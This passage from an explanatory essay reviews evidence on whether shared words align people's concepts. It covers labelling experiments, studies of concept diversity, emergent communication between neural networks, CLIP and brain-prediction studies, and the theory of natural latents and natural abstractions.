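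Besides hearing names, the pairs who talked worked together and could correct each other, and either of these might have drawn their attention to the same features of the pieces. The talp experiments removed both and still found an effect.

The effect of shared names can also depend on whether people want to be understood. In *Novel Labels Increase Category Coherence*, Suffill, Branigan and Pickering (2019) had people sort greyscale pictures of mountains into two boxes, which either had nonsense names such as "rah" and "jib" or had no names. In the first experiment, 200 people sorted the pictures in a way that made sense to themselves, and those with named boxes agreed with each other no more than those with unnamed boxes. In the second, people knew that their categories should make sense to someone else and that the researchers would compare them with a partner's, and those with named boxes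 agreed more than those with unnamed boxes.

In the talp experiments, by contrast, names helped although nobody was trying to coordinate. This is probably because the talps came with their names attached, while the mountains did not. People couldn't tell from the word "rah" whether snow or steepness mattered, so each person had to decide what a rah was. The researchers also gave different people different names, and never compared the two people who had the same ones. A name with no set meaning can't pass on anyone's way of dividing up mountains, but it may encourage someone thinking of a partner to choose a division that the partner would find obvious.

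### How many concepts of a penguin are there?

If sharing words makes concepts alike, adults who have spoken the same language for decades should have closely matching concepts of everyday things. Marti, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), using ten animals and ten American politicians. Each of 1,799 people in the United States got one target, such as a finch, and answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

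The researchers then used a statistical model to sort people into groups with the same concept. The model's starting probabilities mildly favor having few groups. For three people, it gives a probability of 1/3 to all of them sharing one concept, 1/6 to each of the three ways one person could differ from the other two, and 1/6 to three separate concepts. It then adjusts these probabilities based on people's answers.

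For example, in a sample of only two people, the odds that they share a concept start out even. Under the model, people with the same concept give the same answer 88% of the time, the rate at which people agreed with themselves, and people with different concepts do so half the time. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds of a shared concept by 0.88/0.5, or about 1.8, and each disagreement divides them by 0.5/0.12, or about 4.2. A shared concept is more likely than not if they agree on at least 26 of the 36 comparisons. Two people who agree on only 25 would count as having different concepts of a finch, even if they would never disagree about which birds are finches.

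With about 100 people per word, the model found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept and between 9 and 19 of each politician. To estimate how many versions the sample had missed, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. If ecologists see many species only once, they have probably missed many others. The simplest form of the method adds about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the count, where *f*₁ is the number of versions held by only one person and *f*₂ is the number held by exactly two. For example, if four versions had one holder each and two versions had two holders each, the method would add about four. The researchers used a refined form of the method and estimated a total of around 50 versions for some words.

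The chance that two randomly chosen people share a version of a concept is more useful than the number of versions, because nearly everyone could hold the same version even if many exist. That chance was between 14% and 70% depending on the animal, and between 13% and 33% for the politicians. Marti and colleagues conclude that most people we meet won't share our concept, which is true for the politicians but not for the animal at 70%.

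A second experiment reached similar totals by asking a thousand people yes-or-no questions about 105 features, such as whether a finch is smart. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of this disagreement could be about the word "graceful" rather than about seals.

The similarity questions have a related problem, since whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch depends on the purpose of the comparison. Two people who know the same things about all three animals could choose different standards. Each person also answered every question twice in one session, so the 88% figure doesn't show that they would use the same standard a month later. These results establish that people differ consistently in their answers to such questions, but they are weaker evidence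 that people have different concepts of a finch.

We also can't tell from the study whether words make concepts more alike, since everyone in it already knew the word "finch". Without that word, their concepts might have differed even more. Together with the talp experiments, the results suggest that shared words reduce the differences between people's concepts only modestly.

### Do people notice the differences?

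Marti and colleagues also had people guess, for each question, how many others out of 100 would choose the same answer. The typical guess was about two-thirds. It hardly changed whether almost nobody or as many as 80% of the others agreed, and rose only for the questions with the most agreement. Two-thirds is plausible as an average, because with only two possible answers, people will on average agree with at least about half of the others. But people were wrong to guess much the same figure for nearly every question.

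Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *Shades of confusion*, found that people were much better at judging how widely others agreed with them in a different task. They showed 485 people words such as "lemon" and "fairness" and had them pick the colour they most associated with each from 88 coloured chips. Most people chose yellow for "lemon", but their choices for "fairness" varied widely. After making their choices a second time, people used a slider to indicate how widely they expected others to share them. Across the words, expected and actual agreement correlated at 0.88, compared with 0.45 in the study of animals and politicians.

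The two findings are compatible. People can easily predict more agreement about the colour of a lemon than about the colour of fairness, and Murthy and colleagues chose words across this whole range. Predicting which of 36 comparisons between animals will divide people is much harder. A high correlation also doesn't rule out overconfidence, because it would be just as high if everyone overestimated agreement by the same amount.

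Murthy and colleagues suggest that people know about the variation between people because their own choices vary too. The more people differed in the colours they chose for a word, the more each person's own two choices for it tended to differ, with a correlation of 0.81. Someone who picks blue for "fairness" now and white ten minutes later has some reason to doubt that others will pick blue. Still, a person's two choices were closer to each other than to another person's, so each person also had associations of their own.

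### How partners adapt to each other

In a second experiment, Murthy and colleagues tested what happens when people with different associations have to communicate. They formed 107 pairs and showed both partners the same four words. One partner, the speaker, knew which word was the target and could communicate it only by sending a coloured chip. The other guessed the word, and then both found out whether the guess was right. Each word was the target once in each of six rounds, and the partners swapped roles after every round.

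With words whose colours most people agree on, listeners guessed correctly 67% of the time in the first round and 91% in the last. With words whose colours vary a lot, they went from 54% to 78%. Partners therefore started with enough in common to do much better than the 25% expected from pure guessing. A few minutes of feedback raised accuracy by 24 percentage points for both kinds of word, more than the 13-point advantage of starting with an easy word.

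The game changed which colours the partners associated with the words, rather than just teaching them a code to use while playing. When they picked colours for the words again afterwards, their choices were closer together than before, while their choices for words they hadn't played with stayed about as far apart. Whoever spoke second, having already seen the other's first choices, moved further and ended up closer to the partner's original colours than to their own.

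Adapting could be easier with colours than with words, because two shades of green look similar, whereas "cup" and "mug" don't sound alike. The researchers don't know how long the changes last, and they suspect that one short game with one partner wouldn't permanently change anyone's associations. A lasting change would probably require many partners who share the same usage, as a child learning a language has.

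### How people understand each other anyway

Two strangers often have measurably different concepts of a politician, or even of a penguin, but they can still hold a conversation, partly because context leaves few possibilities open. A listener in the colour game only had to share enough of the speaker's idea of a lemon to rule out three other words. Similarly, the two children who group toy vehicles differently will both reach for the right toy on hearing "pass me the truck" if the only other toy in sight is a ball. Their difference has an effect only when they have to choose between things they group differently.

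When that happens, people can repair the misunderstanding. The listener asks "which one?" or hands over the wrong toy, and the speaker says "no, the big one". Repair settles what the speaker meant this time, but may leave both people's concepts as they were. It also requires somebody to notice the misunderstanding. Two people who argue about whether a politician is honest may never ask what the other means by "honest", especially if each assumes that most people share their meaning. Marti and colleagues think this could explain why people so often talk past each other in politics, but their experiments didn't include any conversations.

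The philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a deeper reason in his 1975 essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. He admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His concept of each was roughly that of a large tree that loses its leaves in autumn. Yet when he said "elm", he was talking about elms and not beeches, because others in his community could tell the difference and he meant by the word whatever they would identify as an elm. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour, since only some of the people who use a word need to know how to recognize the thing it names.

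On Putnam's account, unlike Locke's, the four speakers with different ideas of gold are all talking about the same metal, and the child who calls a peacock's tail gold is mistaken about gold. The speakers can therefore disagree about gold, correct one another, and learn from a jeweller what none of them knew. Putnam did think that speakers must know some minimum about a thing, such as that tigers have stripes, to count as having the word for it, but this minimum is much less than a shared concept.

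The division of linguistic labour works best for things like metals and trees, where there are specialists whose judgement everyone else will accept. Nobody has that standing for "fairness" or "graceful". Even where there are specialists, a community may decide not to follow them. Marti and colleagues recount a United States Supreme Court case about whether a tomato was a fruit or a vegetable for tax purposes. Botanists count it as a fruit, but the Court ruled that it was a vegetable because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of the words.

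## What do artificial networks show about the effect of labels?

Everyone who sorted talps and geks had already spent decades looking at things and talking about them, and no two of them had seen the same things. With an artificial network, researchers choose every picture it processes, and they can train copies of it that differ only in whether they learn labels.

### Ten networks and four shapes

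In *The role of shared labels and shared experiences in representational alignment* (2024), Mukherjee, Suresh and colleagues adapted the talp experiment for networks. They used ten image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of 64 numbers. They first trained each encoder without labels on a standard collection of small photographs, so that it had some visual experience before the experiment, as a person would.

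The researchers then trained copies of each encoder on computer-drawn spheres, cubes, cylinders and capsules of various sizes, colours and orientations. Some copies learned to label each shape correctly. Others did a matching task like the one in the talp experiment, without labels. A third group did both. Each copy trained on 120 pictures, and any two copies shared all, half, a third or none of their pictures.

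To compare two networks, the researchers gave both the same 480 new pictures, and each network turned each picture into a point. They then slid, rotated and resized one network's set of points to fit the other's as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for no fit. Alignment is the negative logarithm of this mismatch, so a higher score means a better fit.

| | Labels only | Both tasks | No labels |
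|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3.05 | 2.58 | 1.67 |
| Remaining mismatch | about 5% | about 8% | about 19% |
| Categoricality | 2.11 | 1.87 | 1.20 |
| Shapes identified correctly | 93% | 94% | 70% |

The percentages for the mismatch assume natural logarithms. The paper doesn't specify the base, and the axis of its chart stops near 1.4, which would fit the same results in base-10 logarithms. With either base, these scores are on a different scale from the alignment scores in the talp experiments, so we can't compare the two.

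Two networks were better aligned if they had trained on more of the same pictures. But labels improved alignment even when the pictures were identical, and they made differences between the pictures matter much less. If people are like these networks, two speakers who grew up among very different vehicles could end up with similar concepts of a truck because they learned the same word.

However, the label task itself rewards a network for separating the four shapes. In an extreme case, a network learns the labels so well that it puts all pictures of each shape at a single point, with the four points equally far apart. These points form a regular tetrahedron. Any two networks that do this will match perfectly, even if they trained on no pictures in common.

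The matching task gives a network no such reason to group the shapes. The correct answer is identical to the target, so a network can often find it by colour or size alone and has no reason to ignore features other than shape. The networks without labels still learned something about shape, since a simple classifier could identify 70% of the shapes from their representations, compared with 25% by guessing.

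Mukherjee and colleagues report that differences in categoricality fully accounted for the effect of the task on alignment. We would expect this if the networks with labels were all approaching the same pyramid, but we can't tell from it whether names have any effect beyond teaching the groups. The researchers could have tested this by training some networks to match each picture with a different picture of the same shape. Those networks would have learned the same four groups without names.

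Unlike people in the talp experiments, who only had to hear the names, the networks had to produce the labels, and training corrected their errors. The simulations therefore show that learning the same classification can align two learners, but they don't test whether merely hearing a word does so.

### What a label costs

Separating a network's representations of things with different labels can make those representations less accurate in other ways. *A deep learning account of how language affects thought* (2021) describes a network that takes a photograph as input, predicts the meaning of what it shows, and uses that prediction to choose a label. The meanings are lists of numbers derived from how people use words in text, so the numbers for a pen are close to those for a typewriter, although the two look different. Because the label depends on the predicted meaning, training the network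 to choose the right label also changes the meaning it predicts.

The researchers varied how much weight the network gave to labelling, from none to a large amount. In one experiment, the network had to learn 1,000 narrow labels, including the names of dog breeds. As the weight on labelling increased, the categories moved further apart, and the distances between them matched the distances between the meanings it was supposed to learn less closely. A second experiment used broad labels, such as "dog" for all breeds, which drew the breeds together.

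A label can exaggerate some differences between inputs and hide others. Two networks with the same labels will tend to exaggerate the same differences, which makes the networks more alike but doesn't necessarily make either one better at representing its inputs.

### A colour game without a teacher

The experimenters supplied the labels in these simulations, but a community that is still inventing its language has nobody to supply them. It also seems to face a chicken-and-egg problem, because people can hardly agree on a name for a colour category unless they already share the category.

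Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, simulated a way around the problem. Their agents were simple programs with identical colour vision, modelled on that of humans, and no colour categories or words to begin with. Ten agents formed a population. In each round, two of them played a guessing game:

1. Both agents see the same four colour chips. Only the speaker knows which one is the target, for example an orange chip.
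2. The speaker looks for a category that fits the orange chip and none of the others. If it has none, the round fails, and the speaker adds a new category or extends an old one.
3. The speaker says the word with the strongest link to that category. If there is no such word, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabo".
4. If the hearer doesn't know "wabo", the speaker points to the orange chip. The hearer finds or creates a category of its own that picks out this chip, and links the word to it.
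5. If the hearer does know "wabo", it points to the chip that best fits the category it has linked to the word.
6. If the hearer is right, both agents strengthen the link they used and weaken competing links. They also reinforce the category itself. If the hearer is wrong, both weaken the link, the speaker points to the orange chip, and the hearer adjusts its category.

At first, the hearer might take "wabo" to cover yellow as well as orange. This causes no errors until a round includes both a yellow chip and an orange one. If the hearer then points to the wrong chip, it adjusts its category to be closer to the speaker's. Unused categories slowly fade. Agents can therefore develop a name and its category together, without sharing the category first.

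The agents eventually guessed correctly about 90% of the time. Steels and Belpaeme compared them with agents that only practised telling chips apart, without communicating. They also simulated agents that inherited their categories, where over many generations the agents best at telling chips apart left slightly altered copies of themselves. The table gives the average distance between two agents' sets of categories, where 0 means the sets are identical.

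| | Agents in the same population | Agents in different populations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without language | 9.2–9.8 | 10.1–11.3 |
| Learning with language | 0.3–0.6 | 3.8–6.1 |
| Inheriting categories, without language | 0.05–0.4 | 3.7–6.3 |

Agents that learned without language became almost perfect at telling the chips apart, but each used different categories. With language, agents in the same population developed nearly the same categories. New agents that replaced old ones started out knowing nothing but picked up the population's words and categories, as long as the replacements didn't come too quickly.

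Not all of the improvement can be due to shared words. Agents in different populations never exchanged a word, but with language they were still only about half as far apart as agents without language. The measure adds up distances between categories, so part of the drop may reflect how many categories the agents kept. Even so, two agents from one population were about ten times closer to each other than to agents from another.

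Inherited categories produced just as much agreement without any language, so agreement does not require words. Words produce it much faster, though. When the researchers added new colours, learning agents adapted within a couple of dozen rounds, while evolving agents took about 20 generations.

Agents might also agree without words if the colours around them fall into obvious groups. The chips were spread fairly evenly across the possible colours, but real scenes contain many dull colours and few vivid ones. When Steels and Belpaeme took colours from photographs instead, categories formed without language differed between agents about half as much as before. They concluded that the environment helps agents agree but isn't enough on its own. However, they chose pixels at random and admit that they had no data on which colours people pay attention to. Agents might have agreed more if they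 had paid attention to particular things, such as ripe fruit.

### Agents that agree about the wrong things

Later researchers replaced these simple agents with neural networks and the colour chips with objects or photographs. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018), a speaker network received a target, such as a goat, and sent a message made of symbols that had no meaning in advance. A listener network used the message to pick the target out of five candidates. The only feedback was whether the listener chose correctly.

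When messages could have at most two symbols, the networks succeeded 92% of the time during training. Yet they used only 31 different messages for 363 concepts, so each message stood for more than 11 concepts on average. The networks could still succeed because two concepts with the same message seldom appeared together. If the messages had divided the concepts evenly and shared messages had been the only source of mistakes, the listener would have been right about 94% of the time.

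With messages of up to ten symbols, the networks used 355 messages and succeeded 98.5% of the time. So success can rise only slightly even when the meanings of the messages change a lot. Similar things were also less likely to share a message when the candidates were grouped as in real scenes, with a goat usually appearing alongside a sheep or a cow.

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) looked at the networks' internal representations as well as their success. They used an earlier version of the game, in which a sender and a receiver both see two photographs, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and the sender transmits one of 100 symbols to indicate which is the target. An image network already trained to recognize objects produces a description of each photograph, which the sender and receiver each convert into their own representation.

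Bouchacourt and Baroni expected the two networks to grow more alike while preserving the similarities between the photographs. They tested this by comparing distances between pictures using a rank correlation, as in the example of speakers A and B.

| | Sender and receiver | Sender and images | Receiver and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs (96) | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Failed runs (4) | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

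The networks that learned to communicate matched each other almost perfectly but had drifted further from the images than the few pairs that failed to communicate.

As the networks' representations drifted, two pictures of the same kind of thing became less similar on average. In the sender, the similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while the similarity between a telephone and a cabin in a field rose from 0.02 to 0.94. Drift alone need not be a bad sign, since a network that never has to tell one dog from another could reasonably come to represent all dogs alike, just as labels made the toy trucks more alike.

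After training on photographs, the networks could communicate even about pictures of random noise, which contain no objects. They chose the right pattern 95% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When the researchers made the other pattern the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. This suggests that the sender was comparing the two pictures rather than describing either one.

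In a harder version, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, so they couldn't rely on accidental details of one picture. Only 19 of 100 pairs learned this game. They drifted slightly less, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.37 with the images, but the best pair still succeeded 87% of the time when shown noise.

Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the networks had not extracted any information about concepts, which is probably too strong. The best pair in the harder game succeeded 83% of the time with new photographs, and a symbol can only work for two different pictures of a beaver if it depends on something the pictures have in common. The noise result shows that the networks could communicate without concepts, but they may still have used some.

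Making the game harder in other ways may not help either. In some games, the receiver has to choose from 128 images, so the message must carry more information. But *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that agents could still succeed by turning the raw pixels into a code, much as a short string of characters computed from a file can identify it without describing its contents.

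### Agreeing with a partner and having human-like concepts

Suppose the two children with the toy vehicles play Bouchacourt and Baroni's game with photographs. They agree to say "talp" when the target is the darker photograph and "gek" when it is the lighter one. They will never make a mistake, and they can play just as well with images of visual noise. Although both children use the words in the same way, we can't infer from the words how they think of trucks.

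The networks had one partner each, so they could settle on any code that worked, even one that depended on which photograph was darker. Such a code would soon fail for human speakers, because a child has to use "truck" with many people, about vehicles that they see from different angles or cannot see at all.

*Collaborative meaning-making* (Kouwenhoven, 2025) reports experiments with a newer image network that tested whether the networks would develop more human-like words if they couldn't drift away from the images. The speaker saw only the target, so it couldn't compare two pictures. Even so, the speaker and listener grew more alike while drifting away from the images, and they could still communicate about noise better than chance.

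Kouwenhoven and colleagues then added a penalty for drifting:

penalty = (1 − *SL*) + (1 − *SI*) + (1 − *LI*)

*SL* is the correlation between the speaker's and the listener's distances, and *SI* and *LI* are their respective correlations with the images. With the figures from Bouchacourt and Baroni's successful runs, the penalty would be 0.02 + 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.36. All three terms are necessary because a penalty for disagreement alone would not stop the speaker and listener from drifting away from the images together.

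The penalty made the networks preserve the similarities between images without harming their communication. But they became no better at telling apart pictures such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree, and they could still communicate about noise. So a network can preserve these similarities without using words for the things a person would mention.

The experiments also cast doubt on a common test of whether invented messages resemble human language, which checks whether similar things get similar messages. In Kouwenhoven's experiments without the penalty, scores on this test had a correlation of 0.84 with how closely the speaker and listener matched. A higher score may therefore only reflect the two networks becoming more alike.

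These experiments can't show much about how language changes visual perception, because only the layers on top of the image network changed, not the image network itself. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) makes the same criticism of most work in this field. The games also involved only two networks at a time. Kouwenhoven notes that experiments with larger groups of networks have had mixed results, although larger groups of people tend to invent more systematic languages.

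### Training image networks with human labels

Human words might make networks' concepts more like people's, if invented words can make them less so. People use labels at different levels, so the same animal can be called a chihuahua, a dog or a mammal. Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, tested which levels matter. They trained networks of the same design on the same photographs of 30 kinds of thing. Some networks learned only ordinary labels such as "dog", "banana" and "van", and others learned only broad ones such as "mammal", "fruit" and "vehicle". The rest learned both, some starting with the ordinary labels and others with the broad ones.

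The networks that learned broad labels first and ordinary ones afterwards did best on most tests. They were better at recognizing objects in noisy or blurred pictures and, like people, relied more on shape. When the researchers gave an object the surface texture of something else, these networks chose its shape in 59% of the cases where they chose either shape or texture, compared with 55% for networks that learned the labels in the opposite order. Networks with only one level of label favoured texture.

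Ahn and colleagues also compared the networks with 51 people's choices of the odd one out among three objects, and with brain scans from three people who had viewed photographs of the same kinds of thing. The networks that learned broad labels first were again the best match, but the brain evidence is weak. Their average correlation with the brain data was 0.54, compared with 0.50 for networks that learned only ordinary labels and 0.42 for those that learned only broad labels, and only the difference from the broad-label networks was statistically reliable.

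Every network was given the same pictures, so the pictures can't explain the differences in these results. But the networks with two levels of label also went through a second round of training, which might have helped them by itself. The main experiments compare different kinds of label and don't include networks trained without labels, so they show which human labels are useful but not how much a network depends on them.

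Networks trained only on broad labels still separated dogs, bananas and other ordinary kinds about as well as networks trained on their names, which suggests that pictures alone supply much of the structure. The four ways of training also made no reliable difference to how distinct the categories were. So sharper separation between categories, which Mukherjee and colleagues gave as the explanation for alignment, does not explain why the networks trained on both levels of label became more human-like.

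Gokan and Shapiro (2026), in *Alignment and Refinement*, reach a similar conclusion about colour. They compared 21 networks, some trained only on images and others on images and language. They showed each network pairs of patches that differed only in hue, and measured how differently it responded to them. If a network responds very differently to two neighbouring hues, a category boundary probably lies between them.

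In the first layer, both kinds of network had categories centred on cyan, magenta and yellow. Gokan and Shapiro attribute these to an efficient way of encoding the colours in the images. Language quickly brought the networks' colour categories into agreement and kept them more stable from one layer to the next. It strengthened distinctions already faintly present in networks without language, but didn't create any new categories.

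This fits William James's example of claret and burgundy, in which the names widen a small difference that the drinker can already taste. The effect is milder than the one Steels and Belpaeme found, since their separate populations developed quite different colour categories. The results come from a conference poster whose summary doesn't give effect sizes. The networks trained with language may also differ from the others in other ways, such as the images they learned from.

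### Do networks trained with language match the brain better?

The same problem affects the best-known evidence that language makes image networks more human-like, which involves CLIP. CLIP combines an image network and a text network that train together on pictures and their captions. Training pushes the two networks to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its own caption, and different lists for a picture and another picture's caption. A caption such as "a dog chasing a truck" therefore affects how the image network represents the picture.

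*Image embeddings informed by natural language improve predictions and understanding* used CLIP to predict people's brain activity while they looked at photographs of natural scenes. For each small region of the brain, a statistical model learned to predict the strength of the response from the numbers CLIP produced for each photograph, and was then tested on new photographs. In the parts of the visual system that respond to complex things like objects and scenes, the predictions correlated with the actual responses at up to 0.86. CLIP predicted the responses better than well-known image networks trained to classify pictures, and better than BERT, a network trained only on text.

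CLIP learned from captions, but it also learned from far more pictures than the image networks did, and more varied ones. The pictures could explain its advantage, so we can't conclude from it that language also partly shapes human vision.

Conwell and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, compared networks with the same design and training pictures. They found no evidence that training with language improved predictions of brain activity, but strong evidence that it improved predictions of how people assess images.

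One possible explanation is that words matter more when people judge a picture than when they see it. Someone who has to say something about a photograph will probably think of words for what it shows, and a network trained on captions has learned from such words. Language would then affect people's judgements without affecting their visual system. But the study didn't test this explanation, and not finding an effect on brain predictions doesn't prove that there is none.

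A comparison with monkeys also suggests that a network trained on language could predict human brain activity very well even if learning words had never changed how anyone sees. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Prince, Alvarez and colleagues used the same 1,000 captioned photographs to study visual activity in four people and six rhesus macaques. Large language models accurately predicted visual responses in both species. Macaques have no language, so it can't have shaped their vision. The likeliest reason for the match is that captions mention what is in the photographs, and the visual systems of both species respond to the same things.

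## Would people's concepts match even without words?

If humans and macaques, who share no words, can respond to the same things in a photograph, two people might also have the same concepts without shared words. On the mapping view, similar bodies, brains and surroundings are enough to give people the same concepts, and a word only has to indicate which concept the speaker has in mind.

### How few meanings can a child consider?

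The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined someone saying "gavagai" as a rabbit comes into view. The word might mean the whole animal, its long ears, the colour of its fur or the grass it is eating. Pointing doesn't show which one is meant, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its ears. Yet children often work out roughly what a new word means from a few examples, and sometimes from one.

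John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, build on this observation by counting the examples a child would need to learn a word. Suppose a child notices only whether a vehicle has a cargo bed and whether it is red. There are then four kinds of vehicle. "Truck" could apply or not apply to each kind, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible meanings. Telling the child whether a particular vehicle is a truck rules out at most half of the remaining meanings, so the child needs four examples, one of each kind. With ten yes-or-no properties, there are 1,024 kinds of vehicle, and the child needs 1,024 examples.

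Wentworth and Lorell imagine a child whose visual input at any moment is a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, and the child would need about that many bits to pick out one meaning from all the possible ones. That number has more than 300,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Real children learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must be choosing from a very small set of meanings. Three yes-or-no answers, for instance, can single out one meaning from at most eight equally likely ones.

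Wentworth and Lorell argue convincingly that a child must bring strong expectations to a new word. They conclude that nearly all the work of finding possible meanings happens before the child hears it. But some of those expectations could come from words the child already knows. By the age of two, children know 200 to 300 words on average. A two-year-old who learns "tractor" from one example may expect it to name things of a certain shape because "truck", "car" and "ball" did. The child also doesn't have to find exactly the meaning that other speakers have, as Locke's example of gold shows.

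### When two learners must find the same groups

Wentworth and Lorell then propose that the few remaining meanings are groups that different learners would find in the same data on their own.

Suppose Alice and Bob each run a statistical program that sorts vehicles into groups by features such as length and number of wheels. Nobody tells them any names. A vehicle's group is a latent, a hidden variable that the program infers from the features it can observe. Alice's and Bob's groups are nearly interchangeable if three conditions hold:

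1. Agreement on new data: Alice and Bob make the same predictions about vehicles they haven't seen.
2. Mediation: once either of them knows a vehicle's group, its length reveals nothing more about its number of wheels, and the same is true of all the other features.
3. Redundancy: either of them can still tell a vehicle's group when they ignore any one feature.

A hidden variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

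To see why the conditions work, suppose there are only two things to observe, a vehicle's front and its back. Alice can tell from either one whether she is looking at a truck, so when she sees a truck's front, she expects a truck's back. Bob makes the same predictions. By mediation, his group has to account for everything he can learn about the back from the front, so his groups must also separate trucks from other vehicles, though they may make finer divisions too. But if Bob can also tell his groups from either half of a vehicle, then by the same reasoning Alice's groups must include all of his divisions, so their groups match.

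Wentworth and Lorell tried this on a standard dataset of about 150 iris flowers with four measurements each. They ran the same program twice from different starting points and treated the two runs as Alice and Bob.

| Bits of information | Alice's label | Bob's label |
|---|---|---|
| Total in the label | 1.570 | 1.571 |
| Most that the other's label could leave undetermined, according to the theory | 0.366 | 0.444 |
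| Amount the other's label did leave undetermined | 0.222 | 0.222 |

Labels for three equally common groups can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and these labels came within 0.22 bits of that. We would expect roughly the same gap if Alice and Bob disagreed about three or four flowers in every hundred. Nearly half of the gap comes from flowers that each program was itself unsure about.

However, the test was easy. Alice and Bob used the same program on the same flowers. Mediation held automatically, because the program assumes that the measurements are unrelated within each group, whether or not this is true of real irises. The theoretical limits also leave out the differences between the two runs' predictions, because Wentworth and Lorell don't know how to handle learners who agree only approximately on new data.

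They also acknowledge that a label for a group is much too simple to be the meaning of most everyday words, and that Alice and Bob only find the same groups because both start with the same features. This second limitation matters most for the mapping view. According to the label-feedback hypothesis, words change how much weight a learner gives to each feature, so the shared features that the model starts with may be partly a result of words.

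Wentworth and Lorell would fill this gap by showing that learners also find the same features, which would depend on simpler things the learners share. They think this chain of dependence could end with agreement about which things are near each other in space and time. They sketch how this might work for solid objects and their movements, such as a falling teacup, but admit that the sketch has big gaps.

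### A guarantee, and its limits

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) later proved a more general result in *Natural Latents*. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each has a latent that mediates between those parts. Without knowing which latent Bob uses, Alice can be certain that anyone who knew his could work out hers if and only if hers is a natural latent.

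The earlier argument about trucks explains the "if". The "only if" holds because Bob might not group vehicles at all and could instead use every detail of a vehicle's front as his latent. This satisfies mediation, since someone who already knows the whole front can't learn anything more about the back by looking at the front again. Bob could also use every detail of the back. Alice's latent therefore has to be recoverable from the front alone and from the back alone, which is the redundancy condition.

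The result holds approximately even when mediation and redundancy are only approximate. For example, suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. Unless the coin is almost fair, both batches will have the same majority. The theorem guarantees that someone who knew the coin's bias could work out the majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left. But the proof requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions, which no two people do.

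The guarantee is also about translation, not about which concepts a mind uses. If Bob remembers every detail of a vehicle's front, we could work out from his memory whether it was a truck, even if he never thinks of trucks as a kind of thing. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds to use natural latents anyway, because they are the most compact summaries that still connect one part of the world to another and can still be worked out when any one clue is missing. These are good reasons, but the paper doesn't prove that minds work this way.

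Natural latents don't always exist, either. Temperature is a good example of a natural latent. We can get almost the same temperature from any small region of a gas, and once we know it, learning about the molecules in one region gives us almost no more information about those in a distant one. The difference between cups and mugs probably isn't a natural latent, because there is no sharp line between them, and someone who ignored an object's handle might no longer know which it was.

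### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Whether the world contains enough natural latents to explain people's concepts is an empirical question. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a bet that it does. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, a page on the forum where Wentworth developed the idea, divides it into two parts:

1. For most systems, a short summary captures everything that matters far away from the system, and these summaries are the concepts people typically use.
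2. Many different kinds of mind will learn approximately the same summaries.

A truck contains an enormous number of atoms, but a pedestrian across the road only needs to know its rough size, position and speed. According to the hypothesis, any mind that has to cross roads will end up tracking much the same things.

One objection listed on LessWrong, from Charlie Steiner, is that there are too many natural abstractions. Vehicles, for instance, fall into real groups by size, cargo and fuel, and each grouping helps to predict something. If so, the world limits the choice of concepts but doesn't settle it. Words could then make people's concepts more alike by leading them to choose the same grouping, as Lupyan and Bergen claim. This weaker version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is compatible with the view that shared words shape concepts.

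The iris experiment is too small to test the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell rely more on everyday observations, such as the fact that language works at all, and on evidence that separately trained neural networks represent things in similar ways.

### Do networks trained on pictures and text agree?

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks, even when trained on different kinds of data, are converging on the same statistical model of reality. Pictures and text both depend on the same world, so a network that learns enough about either should represent that world in the same way.

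They also explain why bigger and more general networks should converge. Few representations work well enough for many tasks, so fewer will suit a network that has to do more of them. And if there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to reach it.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea with 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision network placed closest to it. They also found the ten captions that a language model placed closest to the picture's own caption, and counted how many belonged to those ten pictures. Chance would produce an overlap of about 1%. The actual overlap was larger, and it increased as language models got better at predicting text.

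If this holds up, it supports the mapping view. Some of these vision networks learned from photographs without labels or captions, so words didn't shape how they group things. A match with text would suggest that much of the structure in people's vocabularies is already visible in the world. But people took the photographs, and they mostly photograph things they find worth naming.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that 1,024 pictures are too few to test whether vision and language networks agree on which things are similar. In such a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so any two networks will agree on it. In a larger collection, a vision network might match the photograph to a car taken from the same angle, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same model of car.

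| Collection | Overlap of the ten nearest neighbours, vision and language |
|---|---|
| 1,024 pictures | 13.5% |
| 15 million pictures | 0.8% |

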